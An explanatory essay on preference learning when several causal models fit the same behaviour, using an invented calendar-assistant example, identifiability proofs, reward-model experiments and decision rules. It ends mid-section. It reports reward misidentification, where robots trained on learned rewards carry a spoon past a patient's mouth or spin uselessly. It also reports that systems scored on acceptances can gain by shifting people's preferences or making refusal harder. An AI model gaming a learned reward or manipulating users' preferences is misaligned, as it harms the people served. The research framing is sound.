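# Acting safely with several rival causal models of human preferences

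## Why the same behaviour fits several accounts of what a person wants

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from what they do, such as the videos they watch, the answers they rate highly and the requests they accept. Engineers use it to build recommender systems and train chatbots, and it is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But people do things for many reasons besides wanting to, so the same record of behaviour often fits several accounts of what caused it. What the system should do next can depend on which account is correct.

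Suppose an AI assistant manages an employee's calendar, and she accepts nine in ten of the evening meetings it proposes. One explanation, Want, is that she likes evening meetings, perhaps because they leave her mornings free. Another, Pressure, is that she finds proposals hard to refuse and would have kept most of those evenings for herself if nobody had asked. Each explanation is a causal model of preferences, meaning an account of what produces a person's choices and feedback, and so of how an action would affect what the person wants. The two form the assistant's model set, the causal models it still treats as possible.

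The assistant can now move all her meetings to the evening, offer her a few optional evening slots, or change nothing. The table gives each option's utility, a measure of how good the result would be for her, with her current calendar set at zero.

| Option | Utility under Want | Utility under Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Move all meetings to the evening | 10 | −6 |
| Offer a few optional evening slots | 4 | 1 |
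| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |

The optional slots benefit her slightly even under the Pressure model, because she can take one when it suits her. The assistant gives a weight of 0.7 to Want and 0.3 to Pressure. The employee and all her numbers are invented, so calculations with them can illustrate an argument but are not evidence about real people.

People do sometimes say yes under this kind of pressure. In a pilot study by marketing researcher Julian Givi and colleagues, 77% of 51 respondents had accepted an invitation to an event they did not want to attend, because they feared the effect of declining (*Are fears of saying no overblown*, The Conversation). Givi's view is that people overestimate the harm a refusal does, according to *Rather stay home than go out* (2024), a WVU news page. The sample is small, the invitations were social, and having done this once doesn't show that someone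 does it nine times in ten. Still, a yes is weaker evidence of liking than it looks. Social media companies face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Their ranking algorithms use what users do as a guide to what users want, but earlier research has extensively documented a gap between the preferences people state and the ones their behaviour seems to reveal, according to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026).

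### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The entries in the table are already expected utilities, because the outcome is uncertain even when the assistant has the right model. If Want is true, an all-evening calendar might suit the employee in nine weeks out of ten, with a utility of 12, and ruin a family occasion in the tenth, with a utility of −8. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−8) = 10.

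The same calculation can be applied across the models. Moving everything has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−6) = 5.2, the optional slots have 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, and changing nothing has 0. So if the assistant can rely on the 0.7 probability, it should move everything. But moving everything is better than the optional slots only while the weight on Want is above 7/13, about 0.54. At a weight of 0.5, the optional slots have an expected utility of 2.5, compared with 2 for moving everything.

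Whether we can find a better weight in the employee's record depends on the difference between observing and intervening.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to each variable it directly affects. A mechanism is a rule that sets a variable's value from the values of its causes plus some chance. In the graph for Want, an arrow runs from "likes evening meetings" to "accepts". In the graph for Pressure, arrows run from "assistant proposes" to "feels unable to refuse" and from there to "accepts", and her tastes have almost no influence on whether she accepts.

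Observing a variable means finding it at the value its mechanism produced, while intervening means setting it from outside, which statisticians write as do(X = x). *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) defines an intervention as replacing the mechanism for X with the constant x. This removes the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which observed outcomes differ widely from the results of intervening. A quarter of the patients in the model have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people who show it. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived,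 against 32% of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everybody, 40% would. The drug looks beneficial in the records because, in the model, resistant patients make up about 74% of those who take it and 5% of the rest.

In that example the mechanisms are known, so anyone can compute both answers. An agent that learns from behaviour does not know the mechanisms, and two different graphs may fit everything it has seen. Kaptein gives the example of a government agency with data on a job-training scheme, in which people who took the training are more likely to have work. Two explanations fit this correlation but call for opposite policies. Training may lead to jobs, or people with good prospects may be the ones who sign up, in which case the arrow runs the other way and a bigger scheme would do nothing for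 employment.

The Want and Pressure models both predict that the employee will accept 90% of the evening meetings the assistant proposes. If the assistant stopped proposing meetings and she booked her own in an empty calendar, she might put 90% of them in the evening under Want and perhaps 10% under Pressure. The record contains no such week, and another year of proposals would not distinguish the models because both predict the same acceptance rate. A theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that observed behaviour normally leaves such questions about interventions open. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those that suffice for associations.

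Moving all her meetings to the evening is also an intervention. It sets the time of each meeting directly and removes the arrow from her answer to her calendar, so she can no longer refuse even the one meeting in ten that she used to refuse. Both models predict that the meetings will take place, but the effect on her is 10 in one model and −6 in the other.

Trained systems show the same pattern. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. Labels based on ink colour differed from the shape-based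 labels equally often.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models, functions that score behaviour by how much they predict people will prefer it, on comparisons between pairs of simulated robot runs. For a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon, the reward model picked the better run in 97.6% of test pairs. But a robot trained on this reward fed the patient successfully in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. Most of the runs in the data approached the mouth from the front, so "further towards the head" and "closer to the mouth" meant nearly the same thing. The reward model had learned to reward movement in that direction, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues could be sure that the learned reward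 was wrong because the comparisons came from a computer with a known reward function, not from people.

### Risk and ambiguity

If observation does not settle the matter, the assistant's probability of 0.7 must come at least partly from another source. It might come from a study in which an employer privately questioned a thousand similar workers and found that 700 liked their evening meetings. In that case the assistant faces something close to risk, which is uncertainty with known odds. Or 0.7 might be a default that an engineer typed in, which makes it only a guess. The assistant then faces ambiguity, because it has no probabilities it can trust.

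Decision theorists have long disputed whether this difference should matter to a choice, and most of the dispute goes back to an example with an urn. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that many reasonable people make and that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In the version from *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), the urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 10 if it wins.

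| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | black | 1/3 |
| B | red | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | black or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | red or yellow | 2/3 |

Offered A, a bet on black, or B, a bet on red, people commonly take A. Offered C, a bet on black or yellow, or D, a bet on red or yellow, they commonly take D. Each choice seems sensible by itself, but no single set of probabilities fits both. For someone who chooses by probability, preferring A to B implies P(black) > P(red). Preferring D to C implies P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(red) > P(black) and contradicts the first inequality. A and D both have known odds, and a preference for known odds over unknown ones is usually called ambiguity aversion.

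Ellsberg regarded the choices as deliberate and orderly. He thought that people who make them do not expect the worst, but act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices are a mistake. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may well have chosen the contents, so it is sensible to be wary. On their view, people stay wary in an experiment where nobody can rig the draw and wariness no longer makes sense. If they are right, a designer deciding whether an AI agent should be averse to ambiguity should first ask whether anyone can tamper with the agent's evidence. In the employee's office, whoever words the proposals can do so, because the wording influences how many of them she accepts.

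People also differ a good deal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the odds of the other two were unknown, much as in the urn. The average subject was mildly averse to ambiguity. But a model with ambiguity attitudes better explained the choices of 42.9% of the subjects, while a model with one fixed set of probabilities better explained those of 44.8%. Language models seem more uniform. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested several, including small open models such as Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, and most chose an urn with known odds over an unknown one almost every time, far more often than people typically do. These tests cover only how the models answer questions about urns, so they don't show how an agent built on one would treat a calendar.

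### What the agent may be unsure of

Want and Pressure differ on what the employee likes and on what leads her to say yes. An agent can be uncertain about either one without being uncertain about the other.

Even if a person accepts only the meetings she likes, the assistant may not know her tastes well. She may enjoy an occasional evening meeting but would hate five a week, or she may like the colleagues who happen to meet in the evening. The assistant would gradually learn what it needs to know by seeing her make more choices, and more varied ones.

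Uncertainty about how wants produce feedback is harder to resolve. The usual formula for learning from human choices, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives each option a hidden reward r and sets the probability that a person picks option y over option y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An acceptance rate of 90% corresponds to a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of accepting. A system that treats this gap as her liking has implicitly assumed Want. But if she is also under pressure to say yes, and the gap is the sum of her liking and that pressure, then a liking of 2.2 with no pressure predicts 90% acceptance, and so does a liking of −1 with a pressure of 3.2. If proposals are always made in the same way and at the same strength, her answers determine the sum but not how much of it is liking and how much is pressure.

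In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) draw the causal graph behind the data that developers use to train chatbots. In their graph, a prompt and two responses determine two hidden rewards, which in turn determine a label recording which response the user preferred. These labels can also mislead when the people who write the prompts judge the responses. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and like them. Expertise then influences both what users see and what they prefer, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that produces a correlation between the two. A reward model trained on such labels could score jargon highly for everyone. Developers can correct for this if they know which users are experts, but often they don't.

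The assistant's own actions may also change her wants, or her way of answering. After six months of evening meetings, she might have rearranged her life around them and come to like them, or she might have given up refusing. There is experimental evidence that AI systems can shift preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with an AI every day for about a month. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%, so the rise came from the kind of conversation rather than from daily use alone.

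Other preferences seem steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had written down in 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. Daily use among them had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% by 2025, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. People readily agree with their own words, so this figure may be somewhat too high. The result is compatible with the earlier one, which is about whom people confide in rather than how they want a tool to behave.

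According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), training methods that treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for changing them in ways people may not want. If the assistant's score is the number of meetings she accepts, then anything that makes refusal harder raises the score. The paper also compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either leads to undesirable influence or is overly risk-averse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step. These limits require a baseline, which the paper says may in some contexts be close to what would have happened with minimal intervention.

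### Caution, exploitation and deference

An agent with several plausible models of what a person wants needs a rule for choosing among its options. It can average over the models, guard against the worst case among them, or use a rule that varies smoothly between the two. No study seems to have compared these rules for an agent that learns human preferences, so a comparison has to combine results from economics and machine learning and fill some of the gaps with calculations on cases like the employee's.

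A rule makes the agent cautious, or conservative, if it leads the agent to choose options that change little compared with a stated baseline, usually inaction. For the employee, the baseline is her present calendar, and the optional slots change it less than the full move does. Too much caution can hurt her, because if she does love evening meetings, she misses out on 10 units of utility with an assistant that never changes anything.

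Exploitability is how easily the rule can be turned against the person it is supposed to serve. A colleague who prefers evenings might learn to phrase requests so that she accepts more of them, and leave the assistant to draw its conclusions from what she accepts. Exploitability also covers cases where nobody intends harm. An agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring plan may find one that scores well only because its models are wrong about it, as the feeding robot did.

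The rule also affects whether the agent has a reason to defer, that is, to leave the decision to a human who can approve its plan or stop it. Under Pressure, a question from the assistant is another proposal, and the employee's yes may reveal as little about what she wants as her earlier ones did. Whether the agent still expects to gain by asking, and by standing aside when she or her manager says no, depends on how it weighs the models.

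## Proofs and experiments on whether preference data reveal the right causal model

More data cannot separate models that, like Want and Pressure, agree on everything the system observes. It often can when the models predict different observations. After enough tosses, for example, anyone can tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a developer who compares chatbots using only an automated judge biased towards long answers. Collecting more verdicts makes the developer's estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

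### Goals and errors of reasoning

The most general result is negative and comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, so any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits the observations.

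Take an invented diner who orders soup on cold days and salad on warm ones. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward for the dish ordered | Reward for the other dish | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 0 | takes the dish with the higher reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | takes the dish with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed habit |

All three produce the same order every day, but they disagree about what a waiter should bring. On a cold day, the waiter should bring soup under Sensible and salad under Perverse, and under Indifferent the choice makes no difference. The same construction works for any behaviour and any reward function, because some planner always turns that reward function into that behaviour. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Watching for longer would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume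 that the observer knows the whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out Perverse. They measure the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes very little extra code, so a reasonable account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Sensible is also among the simplest pairs that fit, because a program can derive it directly from the policy, but it counts every mistake as something the person wanted. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to record where people go wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture with qualitative support, and their other results on simplicity assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

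Caution cannot rule out large losses either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about an agent that knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could. For example, with two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the wrong choice can earn 2 less than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other method does better.

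An observer needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour. People make them constantly, for instance when they assume that a chess player who blunders did not want to lose. A designer who gives an assistant a model set containing only Want and Pressure has already made several, because the set excludes the possibility that the employee accepts whatever she most dislikes.

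### What each kind of feedback can distinguish

We can learn much more from feedback if we make assumptions about how people turn wants into choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would still fit after unlimited feedback of a given kind. They treat a source of feedback as a function f that takes a reward function and returns data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), we can never tell R₁ from R₂ using that source. This ambiguity is harmless if it doesn't affect what the designer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. If g is that computation, this means that g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

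| Feedback | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Watching someone who always acts optimally | everything except which actions are best |
| Watching someone who errs more often when options are close in value | bonuses that cancel out over time, and how an action's reward divides among its possible results |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with errors of the same kind | only the rewards of events that cannot happen |
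| The same comparisons without errors | at least the overall scale, and in some environments everything except order and sign |

Comparisons that contain errors can reveal more about a person's preferences than error-free ones. Suppose a bad, a middling and a good outcome have rewards of either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. Someone who never errs ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases. Someone who errs more often when the rewards are close picks middling over bad 73% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. An agent may need to know which case holds if it has to choose between the middling outcome for certain and an even chance of the bad or the good one. The gamble has an expected reward of 5, so it is better than the middling outcome in the first case and worse in the second. But the inference works only if people's errors closely follow the assumed formula, and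 Skalse and colleagues warn that real people rarely match such formulas.

For most of the data sources they study, the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is best, as long as the agent acts in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, for the reason just given.

A change of environment can undo this guarantee. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. Rewards of 4 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 20 and −12, so a person demonstrating the task would behave identically under both. If the second result then becomes nine times as likely as the first, the average stays at 4 in one case and falls to −8.8 in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that reward functions compatible with such demonstrations can assign any value to an action whose results have changed in probability. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's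 result as well as on the action itself. They also show that combining two sources of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. Most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so the researchers suggest gathering data from several environments.

These theorems assume that the designer has the right model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses what happens when systems that infer rewards from behaviour use a wrong model. It concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate errors in the model, or the ambiguity that remains when several rewards explain the same behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Preferences are harder to infer when people are still learning what they like or how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners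 whose average loss, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each situation, not how the other actions compare. Stronger assumptions about how the learner makes errors give guarantees that depend on how often the learner visits each situation.

### Choices that people make without looking closely

Most chatbot developers rely on raters' comparisons of two responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds the rater's attention to the usual formula, so the log-odds of picking a response become η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after careful thought, β is how much attention the rater gives it, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed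 choices exactly. The employee's unknown mixture of liking and pressure is an example, with pressure as η.

Raters' inattention can also hide which response is better. If raters split evenly between two pieces of medical advice, the two may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous error that few raters checked for. The standard formula scores the two equally in either case. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which response is better.

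Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's flaws are easiest to see next to B. Although the majority is right about every pair, a standard reward model fitted to an equal number of comparisons for each pair ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises its score.

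Such data contain cycles, meaning that the log-odds around a loop of three items do not add up to zero. They would if each item had a single score. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce cycles, so inattention may not have caused these. Giving each model a single score also loses little information, about 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for noise.

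### Reward models that predict well and guide badly

In practice developers have limited data. They usually train one reward model and check it on comparisons held out from training. Tien and colleagues carried out an early systematic study of how little this check can guarantee, using simulated robots. One robot learned to carry a spoon past the patient's mouth.

In the researchers' causal diagram, some features of the robot's behaviour affect the true reward, and the stated preference depends on that reward and the rater's noise. Other features do not affect the reward but are correlated with features that do, either through a shared cause or because of how the researchers collected the data. A reward model can use these nuisance features and still predict held-out preferences well.

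A robot arm that had to reach a target succeeded in 10% of attempts when trained on a reward learned from preferences, against 83% when trained on the true reward. The learned reward was nonetheless accurate on held-out data, ranking the better run higher in 96.6% of pairs. For a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch, held-out accuracy was 92.8%, but the success rate was 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true one. The learned reward for the reaching arm gave the failing behaviour a score of 45 and the successful behaviour a score of 3, so weak optimisation does not explain the arm's failure.

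The failing arm folded up and spun. Joint speed had a weak positive correlation with reward in the training runs, and spinning pushed it far beyond anything in those runs. The reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, although the true reward did not depend on them. When Tien and colleagues removed such inputs step by step, the arm's performance improved almost in proportion. Removing inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its reward model had learned the wrong relationship between reward and the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which did affect the true reward.

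Increasing the training set from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326 comparisons raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but the scratching robot never got above about 1%. Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model to use. When the labels contained errors, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. In a separate set of feeding runs, hiding the position of the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%, although a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information.

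The exception was a simulated running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. In that case, the reward learned from the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true one. These experiments date from 2022 and used small networks with two hidden layers, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's reward models fail. The experiments still show that a reward model can score well on familiar comparisons and be a very bad guide elsewhere.

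### Conditions for predicting preferences in new situations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state what a developer would need to assume in order to predict choices that nobody has yet made. They treat the pair of responses shown to a rater like a treatment in a medical trial, and the rater's choice like its outcome. Their conditions are these:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the choice that the rater makes when shown that pair.
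- **No hidden confounding.** Which pairs a rater sees is unrelated to the rater's preferences, once the analysis accounts for recorded facts about the rater.
- **Positivity.** Every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

No dataset of text comes close to covering every possible pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace positivity with two assumptions about features such as truthfulness or length. A limited set of features must capture everything that affects the reward, and every combination of them must have some chance of appearing. They prove that, under these conditions, average choices in the data equal the average choices raters would make if someone assigned the pairs to them.

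This result concerns what people would choose and leaves open why. Even a perfectly randomised experiment on the employee's answers would recover only the sum of liking and pressure. Separating the two requires either an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe or an experiment that changes the pressure.

The conditions are strict even for predicting choices. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took chatbot responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined a true reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data.

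| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so developers who use it as it stands are in roughly the situation shown in the third row. Every combination of features was possible here, so unlimited data would in principle have solved the problem. The drop shows how much poor coverage lowers accuracy when data are finite.

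In their other experiment, on confounding, some raters judged how helpful responses were and mostly wrote ordinary requests, while others judged how harmless responses were and wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether a reward model could predict how each group would judge the other group's prompts. When the training data contained no such crossed cases, all three model designs they tried scored just below 55%. Adding crossed cases raised accuracy, as did a design that discouraged the model from encoding which group had written a prompt. But the researchers had to tell every model which goal each rater had, and the labels for the crossed cases were synthetic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better model designs have limits and that developers should deliberately vary the features of responses when collecting data.

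### Separating causes from correlates

Some researchers try to get more out of the data that developers already have. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits a language model's internal summary of a prompt and response into two lists of numbers, one causal and one non-causal, and calculates the reward from the causal list alone. During training, a separate predictor is trained to predict the preferred response from the non-causal list, while the system adjusts that list to make the predictions fail. Another component is trained to rebuild the original summary from both lists, which discourages the system from discarding information. Penalties limit how much information each list can hold.

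Yang and colleagues trained reward models of this kind on mathematics problems and dialogue, using language models with 7 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on data from the same sources and on other datasets. In a further test, they added a spurious feature, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to the start of 80% of the preferred dialogue responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred.

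| Test | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer picked, mathematics, other datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Preferred answer picked, dialogue, other datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Problems solved by a model trained on the reward, other datasets | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Preferred answer picked, dialogue with the planted phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |

CausalRM's gains on ordinary comparisons are modest. On the problem-solving test, a rival method that makes no causal split reached 88.5%. The difference is clearest with the planted phrase, which lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points compared with training on clean data, and CausalRM's by 1.7. CausalRM also did better than two methods for which the researchers had specified the feature to ignore. Those methods scored 66.7% and 67.1%. CausalRM's result depends on the training settings, since removing both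 limits on information lowered its score to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

CausalRM requires no one to specify which features are spurious, but it assumes that the features people care about can be separated from the rest. Yang and colleagues prove that it can recover the relevant information under further conditions on how the data vary. They acknowledge that finding true causes from purely observational preference data remains an open problem in general. If the planted phrase had appeared in every preferred response and no rejected one, it would have predicted the labels perfectly, and nothing in the training objective would have marked it as spurious.

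Even a perfect version of CausalRM would keep both Want and Pressure, because the method is designed to find causes of the recorded preference, and pressure to say yes is a real cause of saying yes. It would discard a model in which the employee accepts meetings because of the font in the invitation, since the font is only an accidental correlate. Methods like this shrink the set of models, but choosing a single model requires outside knowledge about which causes of a choice reflect what the person wants.

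### How much the remaining models disagree

A proof of non-identifiability shows that more than one model fits the data, but not how much the choice between them matters. Doubling every reward, for example, gives a different reward function with the same best actions. Perverse leads to the opposite actions from Sensible, but hardly anyone would include it in a model set. The theorem about losing half of the worst possible amount quantifies the danger, but only for an agent that has ruled out nothing.

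An agent choosing under uncertainty needs to know how differently all the models that still fit the data would value its available actions. This depends on the actions as much as on the models, and the experiments don't measure it either. Tien and colleagues found enormous losses for the scratching robot and a learned reward that was roughly right for the runner, and in Xing's data a single score per chatbot fitted the votes almost perfectly. Each result compares one fitted model with the truth or with the data.

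Frauen and colleagues suggest two tools from causal inference that could help, and leave applying them to preference data to future research. Partial identification calculates the range of answers compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, and sensitivity analysis shows how a conclusion changes as an assumption weakens. For the employee, partial identification would give a range from −6 to 10 for moving every meeting and from 1 to 4 for the optional slots.

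## Three rules for choosing when the right model is unknown

Suppose the assistant has ruled out every model except Want and Pressure and expects no further evidence. Moving every meeting is worth either 10 or −6 to the employee, and the optional slots are worth either 4 or 1. To choose, the assistant has to turn each pair of numbers into a single score. Let U(a, m) be the expected utility of option a if model m is right, and let p(m) be the weight on that model, 0.7 for Want and 0.3 for Pressure. Economists and statisticians have proposed several ways to combine these. The scores for the employee's calendar are calculated from numbers invented for this example.

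### Averaging over the models

Model averaging gives each option the score

Σ p(m) U(a, m),

where the sum runs over the models. This is the calculation that gave 5.2 for moving everything and 3.1 for the optional slots, so the assistant moves all her meetings, as it would at any weight on Want above 7/13.

The main argument for averaging is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown that, when the odds are known, anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Savage extended this to people who do not know the odds. In the version that Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) use, the conditions are roughly that people can compare any two options, have preferences that do not run in circles, and prefer a better prize whichever event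 it depends on. They must also be able to match the likelihood of any event to that of a standard one, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility.

Savage's own list includes the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same result when some event happens, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the employee's office might close next week, which would cancel all meetings under any plan. How she feels about a closure should then not affect whether the assistant prefers the full move or the optional slots. The choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's urn problem violate this principle, so anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable has a reason to reject averaging.

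Savage's theorem concerns the probabilities of events, while the assistant needs to know the effects of interventions. For an agent that knows the causal graph G, the computer scientist Judea Pearl had proposed choosing the action a with the highest value of Σ P_G(c | do(a)) u(c), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes c and u(c) is an outcome's utility. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues extend this to an agent that does not know the graph, in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*. They add one axiom to Savage's, that choosing an option amounts to intervening on a variable in the true causal model. They then prove that, with finitely many options, an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it ranks options by

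Σ_c u(c) Σ_g P(g) P_g(c | do(a))

for some utility function u and some probabilities P(g) over a family of causal graphs. The agent works out how likely an action is to cause each outcome in each graph, averages those chances using its probabilities for the graphs, and multiplies by the utilities.

This "causal Savage theorem" uses one utility function for all graphs, but the value of an evening calendar differs between Want and Pressure. The difficulty goes away if the outcomes are specific enough. "An evening calendar she enjoys" and "an evening calendar she puts up with" can each have a fixed utility, and the graphs then differ in which of these outcomes the move would cause.

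The theorem gives averaging little support beyond what Savage's already gave. Its proof follows a standard proof of Savage's theorem and uses the new axiom to split each event into a graph, an intervention and the values of the variables. Anyone who rejects the sure-thing principle can reject this theorem too. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues also assume that an intervention leaves the other causal mechanisms unchanged. That assumption would fail for an employee who stops refusing evening meetings after six months of them, unless the graph already includes that change. The theorem also does not determine the weights. An assistant that gives Want a weight of 0.4 satisfies the axioms as well as one that gives it 0.7, and it would offer the slots.

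Another argument for averaging does not depend on these axioms. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a book chapter on decision theory and statistics, calls an option admissible if no alternative does at least as well under every model and better under some. It proves that averaging over a finite set of models always picks an admissible option, provided every model has some weight. Changing nothing is inadmissible because the optional slots are better under both models. Under further conditions, every admissible option is also the best one for some set of weights. Somebody who refuses to assign weights and offers the slots is still acting as if the weight on Want were at most 7/13. A supporter of averaging can argue that it is better to state the weights openly so that others can criticise them.

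### Guarding against the worst model

The max-min rule gives each option its lowest expected utility under any model:

min U(a, m), taken over the models m.

Moving everything scores −6, the optional slots score 1 and changing nothing scores 0, so the assistant offers the slots. The weights don't affect this choice. At a weight of 0.99 on Want, moving everything would average 9.84 and the slots 3.97, but the assistant would still offer the slots.

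The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule of this kind in 1950, for experimenters who have no prior probabilities or do not know them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986, published in a journal in 1989) gave it a set of axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They keep most of the standard conditions. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world must be at least as good overall. They weaken independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses a preference between them. They require this only when the third option gives the same result in every state.

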